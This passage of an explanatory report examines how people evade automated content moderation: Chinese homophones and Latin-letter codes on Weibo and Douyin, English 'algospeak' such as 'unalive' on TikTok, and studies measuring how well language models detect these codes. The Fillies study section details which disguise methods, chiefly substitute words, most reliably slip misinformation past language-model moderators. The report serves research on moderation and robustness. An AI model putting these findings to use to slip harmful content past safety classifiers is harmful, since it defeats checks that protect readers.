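To test whether people could read the homophones, the team recruited 22 native speakers online and had three of them read each post. The readers reported difficulty in only 2.9% of 1,824 readings. But they guessed all the original words in only 29.6% of readings, so they often felt they had understood a post without recovering everything the censor had objected to. The team had also told them in the instructions to expect homophones.

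The paper then estimates what a response would cost Weibo. On average, the homophones of a censored keyword matched 5,510 innocent posts in the sample of 11.7 million. Weibo carried about 100 million posts a day, so the daily number of innocent matches per keyword would be

100,000,000 × 5,510 / 11,712,617 ≈ 47,000.

Banning the homophones of all 422 keywords in the study would have blocked nearly 20 million innocent posts a day, about a fifth of all posts. If staff checked the matches instead, at 50 posts a minute, each keyword would take more than 15 hours of work a day.

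This was a real dilemma for an operator in 2015. It assumes that only a person can tell whether a word is being used as code or in its ordinary sense, but language models can now judge this from context.

### Latin letters in film captions

Coded Chinese has since spread well beyond politics. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured it in 200,913 film recaps from 96 YouTube channels. In these videos, a narrator retells a film's plot over clips and captions. At least 73 of the channels also posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and generally had a larger following there, so the captions probably reflect worries about Chinese platforms more than about YouTube.

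Zhao extracted the captions with software and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find Chinese words written partly or wholly in Latin letters, such as "z杀" for 自杀 (*zìshā*), "suicide". Zhao then checked the model's suggestions by hand and kept 2,067 altered terms. This count understates the amount of coded language because it leaves out emoji, skipped words and substitutes written entirely in Chinese characters.

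About 79.8% of the channels altered at least one word, but only 15.1% of the videos contained an alteration. The table shows how often creators altered the listed words on some of the 15 topics.

| Topic | Altered uses | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.51% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.25% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.47% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.23% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.18% |
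| Sex | 1,586 | 2.65% |
| Blood | 3,495 | 2.44% |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 10,082 | 1.79% |
| Money | 2,677 | 1.10% |

Across all 15 topics, creators altered about 90,000 of 3.3 million uses, or 2.7%. Even words about killing appeared in their ordinary form about 94% of the time. If Douyin blocked these words, altering only a few would make little sense, since a single plain "kill" could trigger the filter. Creators might have restored the ordinary spellings for YouTube, but that would be a lot of work for their smaller audience there.

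The narrators also kept saying the words aloud, so a platform that transcribes speech would catch "suicide" in the soundtrack whatever the caption looked like.

Politically forbidden terms, such as variations on Xi's name, rarely appear in Zhao's list. Zhao assumes that creators avoid those subjects altogether because the penalties are too severe. The code words therefore cover subjects that creators consider risky but still worth mentioning.

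### What the word checkers flagged

Creators can run a script through a commercial word checker before posting. Zhao tested two of these tools, Cizhua and Check51, on a random 5% of the caption text, with the altered words restored to their normal spelling. At least one of the tools flagged 61 (35.7%) of the 171 words that creators had altered in the sample. Cizhua also flagged unaltered wording 947 times, and Check51 did so 3,116 times.

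The tools' explanations differed too. Cizhua classed "suicide" as violent language, while Check51 grouped it with feudal, superstitious and pseudo-scientific words. Check51 warned that "murder" might violate the advertising law or had appeared in known penalty cases, leaving the judgment to users. Zhao notes that the tools' sellers have a reason to exaggerate, because a checker that flags too much looks more useful than one that misses something.

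The 35.7% does not measure how well creators knew Douyin's filter, because the checkers' lists are no more authoritative than the creators' habits. But the creators and the two tools disagree too much for all of them to be right about the filter, so many of the alterations and warnings must be guesses.

### Advertisements and superlatives

Some creators interrupt the plot to read out an advertisement, for a used-car marketplace for example. The share of altered words was 1.26 percentage points lower in videos with an advertisement, after allowing for caption length, the creator's following and differences between channels. Zhao had expected it to be higher, because creators had more to lose in these videos.

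Zhao repeated the analysis with the 189 terms that creators altered most often. Zhao writes that an advertisement raised the alteration rate by 3.11 points, but the results table gives −3.109. The minus sign is almost certainly correct, because Zhao writes in the same passage that the general trend had not changed.

The overall decrease doesn't show the differences between topics. The table compares videos that contained an advertisement with other videos that the same channels posted on the same days.

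| Topic | With an advertisement | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 3.02% | 2.21% |
| Blood | 3.40% | 2.91% |
| Killing | 3.61% | 6.55% |
| Weapons | 2.45% | 5.78% |
| Poison and drugs | 2.56% | 5.41% |
| Police | 1.33% | 3.33% |

(The paper also gives rates for all videos beside these, but they don't match its own earlier figures.)

Chinese advertising law prohibits absolute claims such as "the best", and Douyin warns sellers about them, so someone reading out an advertisement has a good reason to be careful with "most" and "first". Zhao concludes that creators with sponsors take more care over the topics that platforms explicitly warn about and less over the rest. This explains the superlatives well but blood less so, and Zhao doesn't know why the same creators relaxed about killing and the police. Sponsors may dislike captions full of stray letters. Only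 498 of the videos had an advertisement, so the differences between topics are tentative. Zhao also found no change in a channel's habits after its first advertisement.

The superlatives are also some of the best evidence for Zhao's main argument, that creators respond to what they believe a platform moderates, regardless of what it actually moderates. The advertising law does not apply to a narrator who says "the first victim", yet creators altered such words thousands of times in ordinary film captions. They seem to have heard about a rule for sellers and applied it to themselves. *The words you can't say on the internet* (BBC News, 2025) reports that English-speaking users also act on folk theories about algorithms.

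The habit can be reasonable even if the belief is probably wrong. Suppose altering a word annoys some viewers and loses a creator 50 views, while a penalty would lose them 10,000. Altering the word is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.5% chance (50/10,000) that the plain word would bring a penalty and the altered one wouldn't. A creator who always alters the word also never learns whether the plain version is safe.

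### Can anyone check Douyin's denial?

Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin, has said that the word restrictions apply only to e-commerce, not to ordinary users. He gave the example of 米 (*mǐ*, "rice"), which people write instead of "money", and said that unofficial guides to the platform had spread the rumour that such terms were needed.

In July 2022 the author Li Shanglong reported that Douyin had interrupted his livestreams with eight violation notices in one day, according to the China Media Project (2022). He said he was warned for saying "making money" but could say "making rice", and that he had to call the pandemic "facemasks". He also could not use the word for a livestream studio, so he called it a "bo-bo room", after the sound of bubbles.

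Douyin replied within hours that many of these claims were false and that it had never made anyone use code words. But its reply confirmed some restrictions. Streamers could mention a "limited-time offer" if they met certain standards, and they had to use "standardized expressions" about the pandemic so that nobody could exploit it to sell things. Douyin also warned streamers who invited viewers to buy things on WeChat, which belongs to a competitor.

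In May 2024, Douyin similarly denied a rumour that it would restrict posts about current affairs, finance, law and healthcare. *China's TikTok Denies It'll Restrict Content on Current Affairs, Finance, and Healthcare* (Yicai, 2024) reports that, according to a representative, the company would stop supplying advertisements to accounts covering those subjects. A platform can therefore truthfully say that a subject is allowed while making it less profitable. One commenter on Li Shanglong's case similarly argued that if a word reduces your views, you are "basically" not allowed to use it.

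An outsider could test the claim about "rice". Researchers would recruit many accounts of different sizes and have each post similar videos, randomly assigned to say either "money" or "rice". They would then compare violation notices, removals and views. The test would need large accounts because Douyin says that posts with more traffic face more checks and stricter standards, according to ganhuoku.cn, so a word that is safe in a video with 300 views might be penalized in one with three million.

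Zhao's study is not such a test because it has no record of what Douyin removed or held back. Douyin could settle the matter by letting independent researchers see which words triggered its penalties. In March 2025 it opened a website that explains its recommendation algorithm and stages of review in general terms, but the site can't show whether a particular word has ever reduced anyone's views. For now, Li Liang's statement is plausible, but nobody outside the company can verify it.

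### Ordinary words as code

Users' beliefs about a filter matter more when their posts actually break the rules. For *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set up accounts that imitated teenagers on Douyin and Kwai, Kuaishou's short-video app. They labelled 1,755 videos that featured or targeted teenagers and could harm them, for example by promoting dangerous stunts or smoking. At least 11.05% of these, about 194, used coded terms in their titles, captions, on-screen text or speech.

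Most of these codes are ordinary words with a second meaning. "Roller skating" meant riding a bike on its back wheel, and "correction fluid" meant an e-cigarette shaped like a bottle of it. Such a code is much harder to filter than "j察" because the spelling is normal and many people post about actual roller skating. To catch it, the software has to detect that the picture doesn't match the words.

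In 23.36% of the videos, possibly including some of those already counted, creators added what Zhou and colleagues call noise: irrelevant slogans, piles of emoji or visual effects that partly hid a cigarette.

The study reports that disguised videos were more likely to survive their first month, but the disguise seems to have made little difference on Kwai. In the study's data, 95.90% of the harmful videos found there in December 2025 were still available a month later, compared with 83.28% on Douyin. If 34.41% of the videos on each platform were disguised (the sum of the two shares above) and all of those survived, the survival rate of the undisguised ones would still be (95.90 − 34.41) / (100 − 34.41), or about 94%, on Kwai and about 75% on Douyin.

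Government pressure had a much bigger effect. On one simulated account, harmful videos fell from 14.64% of recommendations in July 2025 to 2.90% in October, after a national crackdown in September. On a second, they fell from 12.92% to 3.14%. Two accounts are a small sample with no comparison group, but the drop was large and lasted into December. The platforms could apparently have recommended far fewer of these videos before the crackdown.

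### Lists, campaigns and language models

Platforms have tried to discourage code words. Douyin's instructions for sellers give examples of coded words to avoid, as Zhao notes, so a seller who uses one to be safe may be going against the platform's advice. In July 2022, Weibo announced action against homophones and "misspelled words", according to What's on Weibo's *Weibo Vows to Crack Down on Homophones and 'Misspelled' Words*.

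On 11 October 2024, China's national internet regulator and the Ministry of Education started a campaign against irregular language online. According to *Regulators launch campaign targeting misuse of language online* (Jiang, 2024), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, the campaign targets distortions of the sound, form and meaning of words, as well as "ambiguous expressions". It focuses on prominent places such as homepages and trending lists. China Digital Times reports that many commenters blamed the odd language on the censors and platforms themselves.

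The campaign came more than 15 years after the grass mud horse, although censors had removed individual Ai Fen posts within an hour. Censors can delete a known text quickly, but that doesn't stop people from making up new words. The campaign's effect on this habit is hard to judge because Zhao's videos stop at the end of 2024, less than three months after the campaign began. Zhao found no clear change in alteration rates over time.

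By then, coded words had already spread offline. A language teacher who commented on Li Shanglong's post in 2022 wrote that students were using them in essays and often didn't understand what was wrong with them. Film recaps on YouTube also spread the words abroad, to viewers who may never have used a Chinese platform.

Language models can decode the simpler codes. Given only a few dozen examples, GPT-4o suggested the original words behind Latin letters in Zhao's captions, though Zhao discarded its implausible guesses and can't say how many alterations it missed. Douyin also says it can moderate altered sensitive words. If that is true, and Douyin allows the other words anyway, altering a caption doesn't help it pass moderation.

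Models need more preparation to detect codes that depend on pictures. When Zhou and colleagues gave models only written definitions of harmful videos, GPT-4 Turbo found 17% of them and Claude Opus 4.1 found 31%. Both models are now well out of date. A much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, found 92% after training on the team's labelled videos, and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the harmless ones. The training and test videos came from the same collection, so they probably shared many codes, and the result may not hold for new ones.

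Douyin reported that large AI models made its handling of livestream violations 31% more efficient in 2025, according to Huanqiu's *抖音发布2025直播治理白皮书,违规曝光量减少37%*. That figure covers all types of violations, so it doesn't show how well the models recognize coded speech.

An operator could also block whatever its software can't interpret. This would stop many new codes on their first day, but it would also silence people who aren't using one. In 2022, streamers who spoke Cantonese, a language of about 85 million people, accused Douyin of cutting them off because it judged their language "unrecognizable" (Gordon, 2022, *China's version of TikTok reportedly judges Cantonese*).

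## Algospeak on TikTok

English-speaking TikTok users have their own coded vocabulary, in which "unalive" means "kill" and "seggs" means "sex". Researchers have measured how much of this vocabulary language models can decode, but they know much less about whether it has ever helped users evade TikTok's moderation.

### How the words spread

Algospeak is older than TikTok. Early internet users swapped letters for numbers to get past word filters in chat rooms. In 2017, when advertisers were leaving YouTube over fears of unsafe content, LGBTQ creators complained that their videos had stopped earning money because the videos included the word "gay". Some began avoiding the word, according to the *Washington Post* article *Internet 'algospeak' is changing our language in real time* (Lorenz, 2022).

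The linguist Adam Aleksic told Reuters in 2025 that "unalive" came from a meme. By December 2021 the word was in use on YouTube, where a Twitter user heard someone say that "the bad guy unalived his minions" and attributed the wording to the risk of losing advertising money. Four months later, Lorenz reported that young people on TikTok were talking about "becoming unalive" to discuss suicide frankly.

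"Le dollar bean" began by accident, when TikTok's text-to-speech feature pronounced the dollar sign in "le$bian", a spelling users adopted to get "lesbian" past a filter. People then started saying it that way too. "Seggs" imitates the sound of "sex", and by April 2022 some users believed that TikTok had caught on to it.

Creators also shared documents listing hundreds of words they thought TikTok penalised. A beginner could adopt the whole code from such a list without having had a video removed. By 2025, according to Scientific American, people were also saying "unalive" offline.

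The table sorts some common examples by method.

| Method | Examples | Meaning | What a reader has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respelling | s3x, auti$m | sex, autism | Recognise the shape of the word |
| Sound-alike | seggs, leg booty, sewer slide | sex, LGBT, suicide | Say it aloud |
| Emoji | corn, sunflower | porn, Ukraine | Guess or know the link |
| Substitute word | accountant, swimmers | sex worker, vaccinated people | Know the code already |

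Many expressions combine methods. The corn emoji, for example, uses a picture and a rhyme to mean "porn". *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts the codes it found into 11 classes and 33 subclasses, and lets one expression belong to several. Some users replace words with gestures, such as holding a palm up to the camera to mean white people or bending a wrist to mean "gay".

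### What 19 creators believed

*How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug and Yurechko, 2023) reports interviews with 19 creators, which Klug, Yurechko and Ella Steen held in June and July 2022. They collected 70 algospeak terms, searched TikTok for people who used them and contacted 198. The 19 who agreed were aged 19 to 32, mostly American, and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. Because they were chosen for already using algospeak, the interviews show how such users reason but not how common their beliefs are.

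TikTok had notified most of the creators of violations such as harassment or adult nudity, and had removed their videos, blocked their uploads or banned their accounts. The creators considered these videos harmless. One who taught people about sexual assault said that TikTok took down a video for harassment because it contained the word "harassment", and that her videos stayed up when she disguised the word.

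The creators expected TikTok to moderate videos about sex, violence and controversial politics. Most thought it searched captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords, and one suspected it kept a secret list of them. Several believed it also analyzed the audio, so a sex educator whispered words like "vulva". Others wrote "fake body" on videos of lightly dressed people, hoping to keep the software from classifying the videos as real nudity.

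The creators tested these beliefs mainly by trial and error. One unusually persistent creator blamed the words "gay" and "trans" for a video's failure and said that TikTok had suppressed it ten times before the eleventh attempt, with a lot of algospeak, got through. That doesn't show that the wording made the difference. If every upload had an independent 10% chance of success regardless of wording, at least one of 11 attempts would succeed about 69% of the time (1 − 0.9¹¹). The creator would have had to post both versions repeatedly to find out whether the wording mattered.

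All 19 creators said they had fewer problems when they used algospeak. But three suspected that other people were mistaking low view counts for punishment. One of the three called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language", though they also thought it was the main reason that many of their own videos had stayed up.

Some creators enjoyed the jokes, but more resented the effort. One sex educator complained of spending more time dodging "this little community guidelines bot" than making helpful videos. Kathryn Cross, who founded a company that stores umbilical cord blood, told Lorenz that oddly spelled captions made her medical videos look unprofessional.

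### What TikTok filters

TikTok calls the idea that it suppresses certain words a misconception, according to BBC News. Like Meta and YouTube, it says it removes or suppresses posts only when they break its published rules, and that it always tells the user.

TikTok has used word filters in parts of the app, though. In March 2022, German journalists posted 100 words and phrases from different accounts, and 19 of these terms failed to appear in at least three attempts, according to Table.Media's *TikTok filters content in Germany* (2022). DW's *TikTok censoring LGBTQ, Nazi terms in Germany* (2022) reports that the blocked words included "gay", "queer" and "Auschwitz". TikTok did not warn the people who posted the blocked terms that nobody else could see them.

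TikTok replied that it automatically filtered potentially harmful comments, admitted that the filter was badly targeted, and unblocked some of the words. The filter had also blocked the name of Peng Shuai, a tennis player who had accused a senior Chinese official of sexual assault. TikTok said this was because "Shuai" contains "hua", an Austrian insult for sex workers. If that is true, the filter matched strings of letters inside longer words, and changing one letter would have evaded it.

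TikTok also blocks some searches. For *Mapping Ban and Shadow-Ban on TikTok*, Romano, Faddoul and colleagues (2022) translated 47 words about sex and nudity into local languages and searched for them in 11 countries in January 2022. TikTok blocked 197 of the translated terms and returned results for 276. It blocked "porn" in all 11 countries, but "gay" and "lesbian" only in Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. By that summer, it was also blocking searches for some coded terms. When the interviewers searched for "sewer slide", TikTok showed them a message instead of videos.

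These tests show that TikTok filtered words in comments and searches. Creators worry more about recommendations, and a blocked search for "porn" doesn't prove that TikTok recommends a video less when the word is in its caption. Nobody appears to have published a test that randomly assigns "kill" or "unalive" to similar videos and compares their reach.

The closest study, Ibrahim and Girmay's *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), tracked 2,753 political videos from 67 accounts hourly for most of April 2026. They compared views per 1,000 followers on opposite sides of three topics and found no sign that TikTok was suppressing one side to a moderate or large degree. They had too few videos on one of the topics, immigration enforcement, to draw a conclusion about it. They did not test altered words.

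Their data also shows how easily people can mistake ordinary differences for suppression. When they treated tens of thousands of hourly view counts as separate evidence, one side seemed disadvantaged, and the usual test put the probability of such a gap arising by chance below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. But a video doing badly at noon is usually still doing badly at one o'clock, so the second count adds almost no new evidence. When they used one value per account, the gap disappeared.

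Account size can also mislead people about whether TikTok is limiting their reach. TikTok shows most videos to people who don't follow the creator, so views don't necessarily rise in proportion to followers. A creator with 10,000 followers and 5,000 views has 500 views per 1,000 followers, while one with a million followers and 100,000 views has only 100, even if TikTok treats both alike. In an American survey that Ibrahim and Girmay cite, falling engagement was the most common sign that led users to conclude that a platform had secretly limited their reach.

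### Winter boots and a music festival

In January 2025, as the second Trump administration began mass arrests of immigrants, TikTok users started posting about "cute winter boots". The phrase alludes to ICE, the agency that carries out the arrests, because boots stop you from slipping on ice. Tubefilter (2025) describes thousands of videos, many in code, that warned of raids or explained what to do if officers came to the door.

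Some users wrote their messages by hand because they believed AI would struggle to read them. According to User Mag's *TikTok's 'cute winter boots' trend explained*, many of the videos had so many layers of code that nobody could follow them. But the Virginia Fusion Center, a state police intelligence office, explained the main code phrase, "cute winter boots", in a bulletin and dated the surge of interest to 25 January.

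That August, people protesting against immigration raids in Los Angeles called their demonstrations a "music festival". The phrase also caught on in Washington and other cities, according to Axios' *Music festival* (2025). Aleksic found no evidence that platforms had suppressed news of the protests. He thinks viewers liked being in on the joke, so the coded videos did better than plain ones, and their success convinced people that the censorship was real.

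A filter that limited the reach of videos using the word "protest" would have produced the same pattern, so users could not tell from view counts alone which explanation was right. Ariana Jasmine Afshar, an activist who posted one of the videos, told the BBC that she had "no clue" whether the code had helped. It may well have helped on other platforms at other times, since Meta openly limited political content between 2023 and 2025.

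The suspicion returned in early 2026, when investors led by the software company Oracle took over TikTok's American business. Users accused the new owners of hiding videos about ICE and about Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and sex offender. Eight academics checked more than 100,000 videos, including some about recipes and the Oscars, and found that views had collapsed for videos of every kind after a data centre failed, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). They could not rule out that TikTok had suppressed a small number of posts or blocked the word "Epstein" in private messages, which they had no way to study.

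### The price of a better disguise

TikTok does remove videos, and creators who use coded language to avoid this can lose viewers. On one day in August 2025, it took down several of comedian Alex Pearlman's videos about Epstein. Pearlman started calling Epstein "the Island Man", but told the BBC that many viewers won't know who that is.

Suppose a filter tries to block the word "lesbian". The table lists five increasingly obscure versions of the word, with invented figures. The last column shows the share of readers who understand each version multiplied by the chance that the filter misses it.

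| Wording | Readers who understand | Chance the filter catches it | Gets through and makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| lesbian | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| le$bian | 98% | 70% | 29% |
| le$bean | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| le dollar bean | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| dollar bean | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| the bean | 10% | 2% | 10% |

"Le dollar bean" works best here. "The bean" almost always gets past the filter, but it communicates no better than the plain word, which the filter nearly always blocks. Among friends who know the joke, 95% might understand "dollar bean", which would raise its score to about 86% and make it the best choice for them.

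Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, published this May, put the trade-off into a formula. If *U*(*d*) is the share of the audience that understands a message after *d* alterations, and *D*(*d*) is the chance that a moderation system detects it, the evader wants the largest value of *U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*)). They model understanding as a curve that starts high, drops and levels off near zero:

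*U*(*d*) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^*α*(*d* − *β*))

*α* sets how steep the drop is. At *d* = *β*, half the audience understands, and beyond that point most do not. The three researchers call this threshold "Majority Understandable Modulation". An audience with more shared background has a higher *β*, as in the example of the friends.

They tested the idea on false claims about COVID-19:

1. They wrote 20 sentences of 10 to 15 words and checked that GPT-4o recognised each as misinformation.
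2. GPT-4o picked out the six words in each sentence that had most influenced its decision.
3. A researcher replaced these words step by step, altering roughly 10% to 50% of the sentence. Doing this at five levels with seven methods produced 20 × 5 × 7 = 700 altered sentences.
4. Seven language models judged whether each sentence contained misinformation.
5. In a separate test, the models tried to restore the original words.

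The table shows roughly how many altered words it took for a model to miss half of the false claims. ">5" means five were not enough.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute word | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Respelling that makes another real word | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Paraphrase | 3.9 | 3.4 | >5 | 3.8 |
| Abbreviation | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
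| Emoji | >5 | 3.3 | 3.1 | >5 |
| Respelling that makes a non-word | >5 | >5 | >5 | >5 |
| Sound-alike | >5 | >5 | >5 | >5 |

Substitute words hid the claims best, and simple misspellings such as "Kovit" for "Covid" barely worked. This matches what the creators had told their interviewers in 2022, that new words like "unalive" did better than words with symbols in them. (The exact numbers need some caution. For GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, the paper gives the threshold for substitute words as 2.7 in one place and 3.7 in another.)

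Substitute words were also the hardest to decode. One usually stopped a model from restoring the original, with thresholds between 0.5 and 1.2 words across the seven models. The models therefore still flagged many sentences they could not fully decode, presumably because the remaining words revealed the subject. An evader who changes only the most sensitive word may confuse readers and still be flagged.

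No people took part in the experiment, which is a serious gap. Fillies and colleagues used language models as both the moderator and the audience, but algospeak depends on people understanding what a machine does not. The substitutes were also new, so no community had learned them. In one sentence about masks, an ice cream emoji stood for "oxygen". A reader without the key would not be misled, so a model that let the sentence pass was not really making a mistake. The results for misspellings are weaker still, because the curve fitted them badly and some estimated thresholds for understanding were below zero words.

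### Finding the code and reading it

Language models could decode well-known algospeak by 2024. Fillies and Paschke (2024) reported in *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak* that GPT-4 identified 98.5% of 69 terms, apparently missing only one, when each was given in an example sentence. However, the terms came from earlier publications, so GPT-4's training data may have included explanations of some of them.

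A moderator first has to notice that a post contains code. Firoozfar and colleagues tested whether models could do this, using 1,400 TikTok captions from March to May 2026 and 600 posts from Bluesky, another social network. Two people marked every coded expression and found at least one in 44.8% of the posts. Each model then sorted the posts twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with a description of the 11 classes of code.

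| Model | Posts sorted correctly, ordinary instructions | With the 11 classes | Coded expressions found, ordinary instructions | With the 11 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 48.3% | 62.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 61.8% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 53.4% | 58.9% |

The models did far better than older software trained on labelled posts, which sorted about 68% correctly. But even the best model missed about a third of the coded expressions. Describing the methods helped GPT-5.4 most, though it also made it mistake ordinary phrases for code more often.

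Those false alarms would matter more on a real platform, where coded language is presumably much rarer than in a sample chosen to contain it. Suppose one post in 20 contains coded language, and a model sorts 84% of posts correctly whether or not they contain it. Out of 1,000 posts, the model would find 42 of the 50 coded ones and wrongly flag 152 of the other 950, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be mistakes. Stronger models have come out since this test and may do better.

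### When the moderator knows the code

Once moderation software can recognize "unalive", the word no longer helps users evade it. Users can invent another term, but it is only useful once their audience has learned it, and moderators can learn it from the same videos. Small groups can avoid this problem by referring to a shared memory or an old joke that no outsider has seen explained, but they give up the large audience that most TikTok creators want.

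Substitutes with an everyday meaning are hard to block even when a moderator knows them, because blocking "accountant" or the corn emoji would also remove tax advice and recipes. The interviewers had the same problem and had to discard videos in which "swimmers" were people swimming. This ambiguity can also make people avoid innocent words. Twitch, a livestreaming service, treats "cracker" as a slur, and Lorenz was told that streamers had begun saying "saltines" for the food.

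Moderation systems that interpret posts more accurately should also help people who have no reason to hide. A system that correctly identifies a post about grief can leave it up whether it says "suicide" or "unalive". Moderation mistakes still give creators a reason to be careful. *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes how TikTok penalised one of the charity's videos and rejected its appeal. In April 2026 TikTok reinstated the video and called the decision a moderation error.

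### Readers who don't know the code

Algospeak also gets past the keyword filters that TikTok users set to hide videos from their own feeds. Someone who has lost a brother to suicide may filter out the word and still see videos about "unaliving" or "sewer slides". To block those too, they would have to keep track of the latest substitutes, which means reading about the subject they were trying to avoid.

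News organisations have to choose every day between disguising their words and writing clearly. Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says that TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos on drugs or extremism almost immediately. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* reports that her team, which publishes in 32 languages, uses symbols, numbers and asterisks but avoids substitute words because these can be specific to one language or group. This keeps the captions readable, but language models decode this kind of disguise most easily.

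Substitute words can harm a conversation when someone takes them literally. Some TikTok users wrote "mascara" when talking about sexual abuse. The actress Julia Fox, who did not know this, left a seemingly unsympathetic comment on one such post and later apologised.

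## What the cases show about robustness

Some evasions stay in use after they stop working, as face paint did. Others keep working for years because the operator does little to stop them, as misspelled hashtags did. The table compares the eight cases, and "unknown" means that no figure is publicly available.

| Case | Weakness used | Evaders' knowledge of the system | Could they see whether it worked? | Time to spread | Response time | Form of response | What remained |
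|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face paint | Detector relied on light and dark areas of the face | Designer had a copy; wearers knew little | No | Over three years to a mass audience | Three to six years, by coincidence | New detectors, adopted for other reasons | The paint, as protest |
| Masks | Most of the face was hidden | None needed | Protesters could not | Unknown in Hong Kong; about three months worldwide in 2020 | About four months for a ban, and at least four for better software | Law; retrained software | Some protection at a distance |
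| Patterned clothing and car wraps | Detectors miss what a computed pattern covers | Designers had copies of some models; buyers know little | Buyers cannot | Seven years from laboratory to about 1,100 backers | Unknown | Unknown | Footage of clothes that are easy to describe |
| Altered photographs | Small pixel changes shift the feature vector | Designers used stand-in models; users knew little | No | Nearly 100,000 downloads in 12 days | Unknown for operators; about a year for researchers | Unknown for operators; researchers used newer and retrained networks | Operators' copies of the photographs |
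| Age scans | Any adult face would do, and many accounts faced no scan | Little | Yes, at once | One weekend in Britain | Unknown in Britain; over ten months and unfinished in Australia | Account removals; larger fines | Accounts of about 70% of the Australian children who had one |
| Misspelled hashtags | Instagram blocked particular spellings | Users could see which tags were blocked | Yes, by searching | At least 672 variants in under three years | Over six years to a further round of bans | More bans, offers of help, limits on recommendations | Posts with no hashtag |
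| Coded Chinese | Keyword filters compare characters | Mostly guesswork | Deletions are visible, lost views are not | About a day for Ai Fen's interview | An hour for one post; over 15 years for a national campaign | Deletion, campaigns, language models | The habit, even in school essays |
| Algospeak | Word filters, some only suspected | Folk theory | Rarely | Under a month for "cute winter boots"; unknown for "unalive" | Unknown | Blocked searches; models that can read the codes | Words that people now say offline |

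### Why some evasions lasted

Evaders seem to learn fastest when they can see whether a trick worked. PC Gamer's staff confirmed the video-game trick in about thirty seconds, and Instagram users could search for a tag to see if it was blocked. People who wore face paint had no reliable way to check and kept using designs that had stopped working years earlier. But a trick can work or become popular without this feedback. A mask hides most of a face even if the wearer never learns what the camera recorded, and algospeak spread among people who could only guess from their view counts whether it worked.

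Operators' incentives best explain how quickly they responded. Face recognition companies improved their software within months when masks locked out their customers' own travellers and staff. Australian platforms, which lose a user each time they find a child, left many accounts unchecked. Instagram banned more tags after a BBC investigation. After a government crackdown in China, harmful videos fell by more than three-quarters on two simulated teenage accounts. Face paint doesn't fit this explanation, because ordinary progress in face detection seems to have defeated it by accident.

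Even a motivated operator needs examples to train on. Developers could draw masks on old photographs, and anyone can run a public cloaking tool on pictures they already have. Coded eating-disorder videos are harder to turn into training data, because somebody who knows the code has to explain them. Operators don't always respond, though, even when examples are easy to get. A camera company could easily buy a patterned hoodie, but it has little reason to while so few people wear one. Even when the evasion was masks, one developer's program did not improve at all.

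A second source of information can undo an evasion that works perfectly against the first. One unaltered photograph can identify a person whose other pictures are all cloaked, and narrators of Chinese film recaps say aloud the words they disguise in the captions. Again, the information helps only if the operator uses it. Some Australian parents, for example, reported their children's accounts, but the platforms left them up.

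Stored records give an operator more time to defeat an evasion. This is the main reason that an altered photograph loses more of its protection over time than a disguise worn past a camera that keeps nothing. The camera company Flock is cutting its standard storage period from a month to a week, according to the ACLU. Flock says that about 90% of searches already happen within a week. However, it will keep data longer when a search is tied to a case number, so the change does least for people whom the police are already investigating. Instagram is a counterexample, since it had years of misspelled posts on record and was slow to act on them.

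Legal penalties have a mixed record. Bill Swearingen of noRecognition kept the number plate on his test car visible to stay within the law, and Chinese film narrators seem to avoid political terms altogether. But thousands of people in Hong Kong marched in masks on the night a ban on them took effect, and someone in a crowd that size may reasonably expect not to be caught. Penalties for operators also depend on enforcement. Australia more than doubled its maximum fine, but by late October its regulator had not taken a platform to court.

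These explanations overlap, and eight cases are too few to separate them properly. In the 2020 mask case, for instance, developers had both a strong incentive and easy access to training data, so the case doesn't show how quickly they would have responded with only one.

### The rules of the game

None of these explanations concerns how a model reacts to tiny changes in its input, which is what robustness researchers have mostly measured. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked what security problem that work was meant to solve. They define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Most papers on defences, they found, studied a much narrower game:

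1. The attacker receives an ordinary example *x*, such as a photograph, picked at random.
2. The attacker may add a change *δ*, provided that its size stays below a small limit *ε*.
3. Within that limit, the attacker looks for the change that makes the model's error, *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), as large as possible. Here *y* is the correct answer.
4. The researchers count how often the model gets the altered example wrong.

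The limit is supposed to keep the change invisible to people, but it measures visibility poorly. For example, shifting a whole picture by one pixel usually counts as a large change, even though people would hardly notice it.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack under these rules, which require the change to be undetectable, and found no compelling example. In practice, attackers can often choose their own starting point and make obvious changes, as long as the result still serves its purpose. For example, people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Viewers notice but don't mind, because they want to see the fight. TikTok users who read "unalive" cooperate with the evader in the same way.

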